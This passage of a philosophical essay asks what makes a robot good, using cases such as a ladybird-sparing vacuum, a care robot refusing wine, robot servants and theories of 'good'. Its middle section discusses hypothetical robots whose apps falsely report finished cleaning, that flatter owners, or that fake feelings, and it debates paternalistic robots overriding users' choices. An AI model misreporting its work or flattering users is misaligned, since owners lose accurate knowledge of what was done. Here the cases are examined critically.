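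The robot may also mistake other objects for ladybirds. Imagine that there are 40 other small red objects on the floor for every ladybird, and that the robot stops for 95% of the ladybirds and 5% of the other objects. It will make about two mistaken stops for every correct one, so only about a third of its stops will spare a ladybird. The mistaken stops leave the floor dirtier without protecting any ladybirds, so better image recognition would improve the cleaning without killing more of them. Bendel also suggested collecting ladybirds in a separate container for the owner to release. The robot wouldn't have to stop, but it might injure the ladybirds.

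Sparing ladybirds may not conflict with the robot's function. Functional goodness includes the absence of unwanted effects, and an owner who is fond of ladybirds may regard a dead one as an unwanted effect, like a scratch on the parquet. For her, LADYBIRD could be a better vacuum cleaner than one that never stops. For an owner who doesn't care about insects, it is just a machine that keeps stopping. But if it matters morally whether a ladybird dies, it matters in both homes. Both owners can then say that LADYBIRD behaves better, but only the first can also say that it suits her home better.

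Bendel argued instead that household robots don't need a universal ethics, because in many situations at home only the owner's morality counts, and the robot does what she would have done. Some people use their vacuum cleaners to get rid of spiders, and a manufacturer could sell them a robot that does this, though Bendel admitted that it goes against the idea of an animal-friendly robot. He compared the market for such robots to the market for fair-trade products. But customers' decisions to buy fair-trade coffee or not don't determine whether the growers got a fair price. Similarly, a vacuum that kills spiders may do exactly what its owner wants, but her choice doesn't make it right to kill them. Bendel's view is more plausible if he only meant that the stakes are low enough to leave the matter to people's consciences.

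### A fourth glass of wine

Some machine ethicists want robots that can reason about morality, partly so that the robots can refuse to be misused. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, object that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. One of their examples is a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking. If a woman who has had a few drinks tries to escape from a violent partner, the car works exactly as designed but prevents her from driving away.

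In van Wynsberghe and Robbins's other example, an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the robot brings it, it does what its user asked but may contribute to a poor choice about health. They think that anyone who wants robots to take part in such decisions must be able to say very clearly how a good robot differs from a bad one.

The philosopher Erica Neely replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* that the answer largely depends on what the robot is for, so a care robot should probably refuse but one that only fetches things, like the grabber mentioned earlier, should not. She added that someone who agrees to have a care robot implicitly agrees to some paternalism.

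We can use this to judge whether each robot is working properly. If both robots bring the wine, an engineer can truthfully say that the fetching robot did its job and the care robot didn't. But the fourth glass has the same effect on a woman's liver whichever robot carries it. Neely could answer that people's duties also depend on their jobs, since a nurse should ask about a patient's drinking and a waiter normally needn't. They do, but a waiter who happens to know that a customer's pills make alcohol dangerous should say something, even though that isn't part of a waiter's job.

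Neely herself gives a better reason to doubt that function settles the matter. She says a care robot would raise many ethical problems if someone installed it without the person's consent. Its function would be the same, but a refusal that was acceptable when the woman had agreed to the robot could be wrong if she hadn't. Her consent is what justifies the refusal, and even that has limits, because accepting a care robot last year isn't the same as asking it this morning to stop her after three glasses.

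The robot's function can also be described in different ways. If it is to look after her health, the robot should refuse, but if it is to look after her wellbeing as a whole, the robot might take her pleasures into account. Neely recognises this, pointing out that patients may refuse treatment and that in palliative care, where the aim is to keep a dying person comfortable, a fourth glass might do more good than harm. But somebody has to decide what care should aim at before its function can guide the robot, and that is a moral decision that already supplies much of the answer.

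It also matters who decides what a good robot is. In *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting*, a study of how adults of different ages think about robots in the home, four participants suggested that a robot could act like a professional who instructs people and intervenes. For instance, it might interrupt someone's television and persist until they took their medicine. The participants thought this could help older people act responsibly, but only one of the four was an older adult. Four people are too few to show much, but someone who orders a care robot for a parent might well choose a stricter one than the parent would.

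Other contributors to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* try to resolve the case by weighing or ranking values. Susan and Michael Anderson treat it as a conflict between respecting the patient's autonomy and preventing harm. They think the robot should contact her doctor and not bring the wine if the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking because it might be a sign of depression or be dangerous with her medication. This is sensible if she has agreed to it. Otherwise, she may reasonably object to living with a machine that reports on her.

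Adam Poulsen argues that designers should put wellbeing before pleasure. He describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer, but takes back control if she is about to hit something. The ranking seems right for the wheelchair, because a collision is immediate and could hurt someone else. It is less convincing for the wine, where the harm is slow, uncertain and mostly to the drinker.

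Fabio Fossa's example is the hardest case for the view that a robot is good if it performs its function well. A robot feeds a patient who is very weak but whose judgment is sound. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, and the robot keeps feeding her without physically hurting her. An engineer could truthfully report that the robot is safe and does its job well. But if she is entitled to refuse food, the robot or its operators wrong her each time it succeeds at its job.

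### Robots that please people with falsehoods

Suppose a robot vacuum skips the bedroom, but its app reports that every room is clean. The owner expected cleaning worth 7 out of 10, believes she got 8, and really got 5. Oliver's model of satisfaction uses *perceived* performance, so her disconfirmation is 8 − 7 = +1, although the cleaning fell short of her expectation by 2. Deception of this sort hides the robot's failure to meet her expectations, so she is satisfied and sincerely says, "It did what I expected," even though it didn't.

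Flattery is more difficult, because the user may get exactly what he wants. Suppose a companion robot tells its owner that his singing is wonderful. If he believes that it is judging his voice, he presumably also expects it to mention the flat notes, so it has let him down without his noticing. But if he knows that it praises everyone and enjoys the praise anyway, nobody has deceived him and the robot has fully met his expectations. It could still be bad for him, for instance if the compliments make him give up his lessons just before an audition. In that case, the robot does what he wants, but he would be better off without it.

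A robot can also mislead people about itself. Sparrow's objection to robot pets concerned false beliefs of this kind. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* includes opposing views on them. The Andersons think it is wrong to try to make vulnerable people, such as the very young or the elderly, believe that a robot has feelings for them. Alejandro Rosas favours care robots that mimic human feelings. He says this is not deception, because the robot really does follow ethical principles, unlike a person who fakes friendliness to hide an intention to do harm.

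Rosas is right that such a robot is not like a con man, but good principles don't make a false belief true. The robot is more like a nurse who is cheerful with a patient she finds tiresome. Few of us would blame her, partly because patients know that cheerfulness is part of the job. A lonely man who believes his robot misses him when he goes out is making a bigger mistake than a patient who overestimates how much the nurse likes him, because the robot may not be able to miss anyone. Much depends on what the designers lead him to believe. A robot could speak warmly and still answer honestly when he asks whether it missed him.

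Even calling a robot moral may mislead people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that the word invites users to believe that the robot may care about them, which could help to sell it. Neely replies that the main ethical theories, including utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and virtue ethics, don't specifically require an agent to have feelings. Virtue ethics is a doubtful example, since Aristotle held that virtue involves feeling the right things, but her reply works for morally good conduct. Even so, if a shop assistant calls a companion robot "good" because it behaves well, a customer may still think that it is kind.

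### Good nurses and good colleagues

When we talk about people, a single phrase often covers both skill and decency. A nurse who always finds the vein on the first try but mocks her patients isn't a good nurse, and neither is a kind one who mixes up the doses. On Geach's account, a moral standard has to come from a noun. "Robot" doesn't seem to supply one, though perhaps the name of a role could.

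Nyholm and Smids (2020), in *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?*, examine one such role. People already work beside robots that fetch goods, disarm bombs and lift patients, and some treat them as good colleagues. As The Ethics Blog (2020) explains, Nyholm and Smids propose criteria for being a good colleague and then ask whether robots can meet them. They conclude that robots can behave in ways that meet many of the criteria. Likely examples are being reliable and passing on information in time. They also argue that it is easier for a robot to be a good colleague than a good friend or romantic partner, because we care more about the inner lives of our friends and lovers.

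This seems right about much of working life. If a colleague always hands over the correct tool, it doesn't matter much what he is thinking about. But good colleagues also do things that are harder to build into a machine, such as telling the manager that a plan is dangerous, and workers may not want a robot to do them. The main finding of one interview study is its title, *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*. A robot like that could meet its co-workers' expectations without ever doing what they most value in a human colleague.

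It is also unclear whether a robot can be a colleague at all. According to *Collegial Relationships*, two people typically count as colleagues if they share any two of three things: the content of their work, their institution, and their level of responsibility. A warehouse robot shares the work but has no responsibility to share, so whether it counts as a colleague depends on whether it belongs to the institution. The company owns the robot, but it also owns the forklift that moves the same boxes, and nobody counts the forklift as a colleague. In von Wright's terms, the robot may still be good *as* a colleague without being one.

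Something similar may be true of nursing. van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works among frail people, and its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, monitors emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. On this view, a robot that lifts patients can be good hospital equipment, and only the people who use it need to be good nurses.

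Fossa objects that Corti is the wrong example, because it only helps a person with a task. If people need moral judgment to do a task, he argues, a machine that takes over the whole task also takes over a moral role, which its designers can either provide for or ignore.

They disagree about what the task includes. A nurse who lifts a man out of the bath may also notice that he is embarrassed and reach for a towel. If she is still in the room when a robot does the lifting, the robot only needs to lift him safely, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins say. But if the hospital has sent her to another ward, nobody notices his embarrassment, and he gets poor care even though the robot lifts him well. Gunkel mentions in *The Rights of Machines* that the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has asked whether machines can provide "good care" and not merely acceptable care. This example suggests that the answer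 depends as much on who else is there as on the machine.

### Good servants

Obedience and goodness are easiest to confuse in a servant. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should be "servants you own", not companions or peers. Despite the title, she says she doesn't mean people you own. She thinks that people determine a robot's goals, directly or indirectly, and remain responsible for what it does. A robot could even count as an extension of its owner. She also thinks that manufacturers have a duty to build robots to which their owners have no obligations. If a robot's body is mass-produced and its memories are backed up elsewhere, a rescuer at a fire can save a person instead of the robot without hesitating.

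In the film *Robot & Frank*, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins discuss, Frank, a retired burglar, persuades his robot to help him start stealing again. On Bryson's view, the robot could be an excellent servant, and the blame would fall on Frank. But a human servant who helped with a burglary would share the blame, and a good one might refuse. So "good servant" means less when applied to Bryson's robots than to a butler. "Good tool" would be a safer description, because people don't mistake a tool's usefulness for virtue. Bryson wonders whether people who want a robot peer really want one "that will never argue". Such a companion would be obedient in much the same way as the robot that praises its owner's singing.

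The philosopher Steve Petersen (2007) defended designing intelligent robots that want to serve people in *The ethics of robot servitude*. In *Designing People to Serve*, he supposes that such a robot would be an artificial person, with the same moral standing as a human being, whose greatest pleasure is doing laundry. He argues that it may be permissible to make one because the robot wants to do the laundry, so it is pursuing its own ends as well as ours, and we aren't using it merely as a means.

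An obvious objection is that designing someone's desires takes away her freedom. Petersen replies that we didn't choose our own basic desires either, and that an artificial person could reason her way out of hers, as Gandhi could decide not to eat. If she did, it would be wrong to make her keep doing laundry. If she still wanted to do it but nudity came into fashion and the washing ran out, we would have to help her by dirtying some clothes. He still feels there is "something ethically fishy" about all this, though he doesn't trust the feeling very much.

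Petersen's launderer is more than obedient, because she could refuse, but her eagerness to serve doesn't make her good. She might wash the blood out of a murderer's shirt as happily as she washes the sheets. Petersen also describes an artificial person who gets great pleasure from making other people happy. She sounds much more like a good person, and for that reason she would probably be a less obedient servant, since she would care about Frank's victims as well as Frank. Petersen takes another example from Mark Walker, a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after your children, Jack and Jill. You could truthfully call it a wonderful nanny, but other parents might wonder what it would do to a child who pushed Jill off a swing.

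A role can help reconcile skill and decency when it requires both. A care robot choosing between keeping to its timetable and letting a patient finish dressing could take a good nurse as its guide. But not every role requires decency. A good hangman needs a steady hand and a knowledge of knots, and a good burglar needs to be quiet. "Nurse" seems to differ from these because we approve of what nurses do for people and expect them to treat patients decently. So we have to judge a role before we can use it as a moral standard, just as we had to decide what care should aim at before we could work out from its function what the robot should do about the wine.

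A decent role can serve a bad purpose. A prison might use a robot nurse to keep prisoners well enough for the next interrogation under torture. The robot could be gentle, never get a dose wrong, and do everything the staff expect, and it still ought not to be there. A human nurse in the same job could refuse to go on, and refusing might be the only way left for her to be a good nurse.

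## Why is there no single definition of a good robot?

A single definition of "good robot" would settle whether the prison's gentle and reliable robot nurse is good. Philosophers have proposed several general accounts of "good" that we could apply to robots. According to the oldest, doing one's work well includes acting rightly.

### What work belongs to a robot?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that a good human being does the work of a human being well, just as a good lyre-player plays the lyre well. Carpenters and tanners have their work, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so he thought it would be odd if human beings as such had none. He looked for something that only humans do. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive things, which left living by reason. He concluded that a good human being lives by reason well, which he took to mean with virtue.

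If the argument works, a good man and a good lyre-player are both good because each does his own work well. By analogy, a good robot would do a robot's own work well. The prison's nurse would fail this definition if a robot's own work includes treating people rightly.

But Aristotle's method doesn't find any work that only robots do. Cars and lifts also move, thermostats also sense their surroundings, and a washing machine finishes its job alone once someone has pressed the button. That leaves robots with roughly the function of moving about and doing physical tasks without a person at the controls, the same thin function that "robot" seemed to have when compared with "saw". A robot that picks locks can do this as well as one that empties the dishwasher.

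The method is also doubtful in itself, because an activity can be unique to one kind of thing without being its function. For example, as far as anyone knows, only human beings fill in tax returns, but that isn't the function of a human being.

The best defence of the argument is that working unaided brings duties. Someone pushing an ordinary vacuum cleaner watches out for the cat. Fossa argued in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* that a machine that takes over a whole task also takes over its moral side. If so, a robot vacuum that isn't safe near a cat has taken over only part of the cleaning.

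This makes some right conduct part of the robot's function, but only as much as the job requires. The prison's robot nurse took over a job that requires gentleness, and it was gentle. The problem was the prison's reason for wanting healthy prisoners.

Aristotle noticed a difference between crafts and virtues that makes it hard to reduce one to the other. The goodness of a craft's product lies in the product itself. For example, a grammatical sentence is still grammatical if its writer got it right by luck or because a friend prompted her. But a person acts justly only if he knows what he is doing, chooses it for its own sake, and acts from a firm character. Functional goodness follows the rule for crafts, since a floor is clean whatever cleaned it. Moral goodness of conduct is also closer to a craft than to a virtue in this respect, because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. That may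 be why people find it easier to credit a robot with good conduct than with good character.

### Answering to interests

Another approach is to define "good" by what people want from a thing rather than by the thing's own work. The American philosopher Paul Ziff ended his book *Semantic Analysis* (1960) by defining "good" as "answering to certain interests", an analysis that the online profile *Paul Ziff (1920-2003)* calls a classic.

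Defining "good" as answering to certain interests fits all three judgments about the robot vacuum. A vacuum that lifts the grit answers to its owner's interest in a clean rug, and one that stops in time answers to the cat's interest in not having its tail hurt. One that finishes before the guests arrive answers to whatever its owner was hoping for that afternoon. But a vacuum that runs at the neighbour's cat also answers to an interest if its owner dislikes the cat. The definition covers all these cases because "certain" leaves open which interests count, and that is what people disagree about when they disagree about whether a robot is good.

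Stephen Finlay developed a more exact theory along these lines in *Confusion of Tongues* (2014). According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, he takes "good" to mean something like "with such properties as conduce to conversationally salient ends". An end is salient if the people talking have it in mind, and a property conduces to an end if it makes the end more likely.

Suppose a new brush raises the chance of a clean kitchen from 60% to 80%, and a bumper sensor raises the chance that the cat gets through the afternoon unhurt from 97% to 99.9%. The brush is good relative to the goal of a clean kitchen, and the sensor relative to the goal of an unhurt cat. Starting an hour early may be good relative to what the owner hopes for. "Good" has the same meaning in each case, but which goal it is relative to depends on the conversation.

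Finlay's treatment of "ought" is similar. Matthew Chrisman, in a review of *Confusion of Tongues*, explains it with a fugitive called Max. "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" means that, if we assume that Max does evade arrest, he is more likely to have mingled with the crowd than to have done any of the relevant alternatives. In symbols, with E for the end, B for the background facts and A for the action:

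> To achieve E, Max ought to do A, if P(A | E and B) > P(A′ | E and B) for every relevant alternative A′.

"Must" is stronger and requires a probability of 1.

Finlay attributes the approval in the word "good", which Hare thought was its main point, to how speakers use the word. Another review of the book, *Confusion of Tongues* (2015), compares this to telling someone who is kicking a photocopier that he has to log in to make it scan. Strictly speaking, the remark only describes how the copier works, but anyone would take it as advice to log in. Similarly, someone in a shop who says "the one with the bumper sensor is good" could be describing what the sensor makes likely and also recommending that the listener buy that robot.

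The theory explains why we use one word for such different things, which is a real gain. But it moves the variety from the meaning of "good" into the list of ends. Suppose one person has a clean floor in mind and says that the vacuum that stops for ladybirds isn't good. Another has the ladybirds in mind and says that it is. On Finlay's account both can be right, and nothing in the meaning of "good" favours either end. (To be fair, the meaning of "tall" doesn't tell a builder how tall to make a door.)

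### Demands that ignore what anyone wants

Moral demands are supposed to apply even to people who don't care about them, which seems to be a problem for any definition based on ends. Finlay answers that the end doesn't have to be one the agent wants. "Max ought to turn himself in" can mean that he ought to do so relative to the end of doing what is morally right, and this can be true even if Max has no interest in doing right. Chrisman explains that speakers often leave the end unmentioned because this puts pressure on Max to change what he wants.

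Defining "ought" relative to a goal suits robots quite well, since a vacuum may not want anything. "It ought to stop for the cat" can be true relative to the goal of keeping animals unhurt, whatever the vacuum's owner thinks of the cat. But "it ought to run at the cat" can be just as true relative to the goal of frightening it. Someone who makes a moral demand usually means more than that an action serves a particular goal, because she also thinks the owner shouldn't aim to frighten the cat.

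We could evaluate a person's end by a further end, such as living morally, but then the same question arises about that one. Chrisman considers "Max ought to live morally", where the speaker means for its own sake. On Finlay's account, the end can then be that Max lives morally. The probability that Max lives morally, given that he lives morally, is 1, so the sentence is true but trivial. But by the same reasoning, it would also be true that Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake, or that a robot vacuum ought to circle one table leg all night for its own sake.

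Finlay can say that we reject such claims because we don't share the preference behind them. On his view, many moral disagreements are partly clashes of preference, even though the claims are true or false. This will not satisfy people who think the owner is *mistaken* about the cat and doesn't merely want something different.

Chrisman also doubts that living morally is an outcome. For Aristotle, helping someone in need is part of living morally, not a way of bringing it about as a separate state of affairs. Probabilities don't capture this relationship well, because living morally and helping the needy each make the other more likely, yet only one explains why the other matters. The difficulty is smaller for robot vacuums, where the moral end is usually a plain outcome, such as leaving a cat's tail unharmed.

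### Adding up the scores

Perhaps a definition could simply combine the three senses, without finding anything they have in common. Suppose testers mark three robots out of 10 for functional goodness, moral goodness of conduct and expectation-relative goodness. Robot P gets 9, 4 and 6, robot Q gets 6, 9 and 5, and robot R gets 7, 6 and 9. We multiply each mark by a weight, add the results, and call the robot with the highest total the best.

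| Weights for function, morality, expectation | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **7.4** | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5.4 | **7.6** | 6.8 |
| Equal | 6.3 | 6.7 | **7.3** |

Each robot ranks first under one set of weights. Testing the robots more carefully wouldn't show which set is correct, because the weights express how much a clean floor matters compared with not hurting a cat. Someone has to decide that before anyone can calculate an overall score.

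Leaving the weights out doesn't avoid the problem. If a magazine marks function out of 30 and the other two out of 10, then adds up the marks, it gives function three times the weight. P gets 37, R gets 36 and Q gets 32, which is the ranking in the top row of the table. Equal weights are no more neutral, because they treat what an owner happened to expect as exactly as important as whether her robot hurts anyone.

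Another problem is that the expectation mark can change even if the robot doesn't. R gets 9 partly because its buyers expected little. If a boastful advertisement raised their expectations and cut that mark to 5, R's three marks would add up to 18, against 19 for P and 20 for Q. Under equal weights, R would drop from first place to last.

Asking owners to vote on the weights would be a good way for a company to find out what they care about. It would be less suitable for deciding how much a neighbour's cat matters, because only owners would vote.

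Adding up the marks also lets a robot make up for any wrong by cleaning well enough. Imagine a vacuum that cleans perfectly, maims every animal it meets and delights its owner, so that its marks are 10, 0 and 10. Under equal weights it ties with Q and beats P. Many people would say that a moral failing this serious should rule a robot out, however well it cleans. If a robot needs at least 5 for morality before its other marks count, both this vacuum and P are ruled out whatever the weights.

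Aristotle held a similar view about some human actions. He thought that courage lies between too much fear and too little, but that there is no right amount of theft or murder. He also said that adultery is wrong regardless of the woman or the time.

Still, a veto can't apply to every moral failing. A vacuum that occasionally sucks up a ladybird has probably done something slightly bad, which a good record elsewhere might outweigh. Every robot also has some chance of hurting someone, so a veto on all risk would rule out every robot. Hansson noted that a viewpoint such as ethics has several dimensions, even though we treat it as one when we say "morally good". P's mark of 4 might come from years of small discourtesies or from one terrible habit, and only the terrible habit seems to call for a veto. Someone would have to find out the reason for the 4 before deciding whether to veto P or weigh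 the 4 against its other marks.

### Is "good" ambiguous?

There would be no reason to expect one definition of "good" if the word were ambiguous in the way "sharp" is. A knife and a musical note can both be sharp, but nobody looks for a quality they share. Aristotle, in the *Topics*, thought "good" was ambiguous because good food gives pleasure, good medicine produces health, and a good soul is temperate, courageous or just.

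A word can apply to different sorts of thing without being ambiguous, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "uncle", which has one meaning that covers both a mother's brother and a father's brother. Bach (1998), in *Ambiguity*, says we should also distinguish ambiguity from vagueness and from dependence on context.

*Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* describes a common test linguists use to tell whether a word is ambiguous. They build a sentence that would need the word to have two meanings at once. If the word is ambiguous, the sentence should sound wrong. "The knife and the top note were sharp" sounds like a pun, as we would expect if "sharp" is ambiguous.

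"The vacuum's suction and its treatment of the cat were both good" doesn't sound like a pun, and neither does "The clean floor, the unhurt cat and the pleasant surprise were all good." So "good" in the three judgments doesn't seem to be three separate words that happen to sound alike.

The test can detect real ambiguity in "good." In "The vacuum was stuck for a good hour," "a good hour" means at least an hour and isn't praise. "The motor and the hour were good" can't mean that the motor was powerful and the hour was a full one. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *On Goodness*, treats this "good" of quantity as a different word from the "good" of evaluation.

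Passing the test doesn't prove that a word has only one sense. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, uses "polysemy" for a word's having more than one sense, often closely related ones. "The book is heavy but badly argued" sounds fine, although "heavy" describes the paper and "badly argued" describes the text. Moldovan reports the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn's 2018 argument that such tests are unreliable for polysemy. The test therefore gives good evidence that "good" isn't like "sharp", but doesn't settle whether it is like "book".

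Other tests are even less decisive. The best-known, according to *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy*, is the test by contradiction, which looks for a sentence that is true on one reading and false on another in the same situation. This test can't separate a change of meaning from a change of standard. "P is good" seems to pass, since P cleans well but behaves badly. But "Simon is large" also passes if Simon is large for an ant but small for an animal, and that doesn't make "large" ambiguous.

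Aristotle proposed testing whether a word is ambiguous by checking whether it has different opposites. The opposite of a sharp note is a flat one, but the opposite of a sharp blade is a dull one. This test does not settle whether "good" is ambiguous. A robot can clean *poorly*, act *wrongly* or be *disappointing*, but "bad" will do for all three. Nor do different opposites always show that a word is ambiguous. The opposite of an old man is a young one and the opposite of an old car is a new one, but few people would conclude that "old" is two words.

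Aristotle also suggested that we can compare things only if the word used to compare them applies to both in the same sense. A knife can't be sharper than a musical note, for example. But an owner can sensibly say that her vacuum's cleaning is better than its manners, even if she can't say by how much. This is weak evidence that "good" has a single meaning, because Aristotle may not have kept to his own rule. *Aristotle on Comparison* argues that comparisons across different senses are essential to his picture of the cosmos.

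### Related senses or one sense?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle still thought that "good" had as many senses as "being", but he did not think they shared a name by chance. He asked whether they derived from one good, all contributed to one good, or were connected by analogy, and left the question for another occasion.

A word's senses can be related through a central one. For example, we call a walk healthy because it produces health and a complexion healthy because it is a sign of health, so both senses depend on the health of a body. Ward's *Aristotle on Homonymy* lists "good" among the words whose senses are related in this way.

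Benefit is a plausible core meaning for "good robot", but it explains why we often care whether a robot is good better than it explains what the word means. Von Wright derived moral goodness from the notion of the beneficial, and cleaning a floor or meeting an owner's hopes usually benefits someone. But a cigarette-rolling machine can be excellent without doing its owner any good. Von Wright himself denied that the forms of goodness have a single concept behind them.

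Geach held that "good" has one meaning but that its standard varies with the noun. He called it "mere prejudice" to think that good things must all meet one condition or else the word is hopelessly ambiguous. Other philosophers allow the standard to vary with the occasion too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sue, who is performing at a dance recital. "Sue is good" then means that she is a good dancer, though she might not be a good human being. If someone watches a vacuum called Dusty steer round the cat and says "Dusty is good", they are probably judging it by its steering.

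Wolfsdorf gives the most detailed version. He thinks that to be good, in the evaluative sense, is to serve a purpose, and that there are at least four basic kinds of purpose. Unlike "tall", which has only the dimension of height, "good" has many dimensions, and speakers often specify the one they mean. Zoltán Szabó thinks that "good" contains a grammatical blank that the context has to fill, but Wolfsdorf thinks that the grammar allows a speaker to specify a dimension without requiring it. On either view, a buyer who hears only that a robot is good has reason to ask in what way it is good.

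This account fits the evidence best. It explains why the sentence about suction and the cat isn't a pun, why P can be good in one conversation and not in another, and why attempts to define "good robot" keep failing. A definition broad enough to cover every use, such as "serves a purpose" or "answers to certain interests", doesn't specify the standard a robot must meet. Adding a standard, such as clean floors or unhurt cats, makes the definition too narrow to cover the other uses.

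### Words borrowed from living things

People have always talked about good knives, so they can call a robot vacuum good without borrowing the word from living things. But "considerate", "obedient" and "well-behaved" do come from people and animals.

In *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*, Fossa examines how this happens with words such as "autonomous", "creative" and "trustworthy". Words for tools seem to leave something out when we talk about a machine that acts by itself, so we use words for living things. The resemblance is partly by design, because engineers often build such machines to take over something that a person or an animal used to do. Fossa quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who called a machine that performs the function of its original an "operative image".

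Fossa distinguishes imitation from duplication. If a robot vacuum duplicated a considerate guest, "considerate" would apply to both in the same sense. If it only imitates one, the word applies by analogy, and we have to keep track of the differences as well as the similarities. Both stop before reaching the cat, but the guest stops because she cares about the cat. Calling the vacuum considerate is harmless as long as nobody infers that the vacuum cares too.

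Fossa also warns that applying a human word to robots can change what it means when applied to people. A hospital that gets used to calling a robot a good nurse because it always brings pills on time may start to judge its human nurses mainly by punctuality, which is easier to measure than whether they notice that a patient is frightened.

Common usage can't settle whether a robot is considerate, even if enough people call it that. In 1950, Alan Turing called it absurd to answer the question "Can machines think?" with an opinion poll, though he predicted in the same article that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Fossa agrees that usage isn't enough. We can't stop talking about robots in borrowed words, but we can give reasons for preferring one word to another. "Careful" may be a better word than "kind" for a robot vacuum,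 because it suggests less about what goes on inside.

### Why this doesn't make it a matter of opinion

Whether a robot is good can still be a matter of fact even though the standard varies. Whether Paolo counts as tall depends on whether we compare him with jockeys or basketball players, but his height is a fact. In an example that Wolfsdorf uses, it stops him from standing upright in a cabin. Likewise, if an owner means by "the best vacuum" the one that lifts the most grit from her rug, she can be wrong about which one that is.

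Even if a good robot is defined as one that meets its owner's expectations, the owner can be wrong about whether her robot is good. If a robot vacuum's app falsely reports that the bedroom is clean, she may be satisfied, but the vacuum has still fallen short of what she expected.

Choosing the standard takes judgment, but people can choose badly. A reviewer who ranked vacuums by the colour of their boxes would be giving readers poor advice. People who disagree about weights can still agree on which robot is best. If one person gives morality 20% of the weight, another gives it 40%, and both split the rest equally between function and expectation, they both rank R first. Q overtakes R only when morality gets more than about 45%. A new model of R with marks of 8, 7 and 10 would beat the old one under every set of weights.

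Sport has long had this problem. The officials who drew up the decathlon scoring tables had to decide how much time in the hurdles is worth an extra metre in the javelin. Different tables would sometimes produce a different winner, and athletes can argue about whether the tables are fair, but who won under the tables in force is a matter of arithmetic.

Moral standards are harder to settle because nobody has laid them down in a specification. Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgments are true in the way that measurements are, and the variety of things we call good doesn't settle that dispute. An owner who doesn't care about the neighbour's cat may sincerely call his robot vacuum good after it has run over the cat's tail. His neighbour can agree with him about the suction and still ask why the cat's pain shouldn't count, and it would be a weak answer to say that he wasn't using that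 standard.
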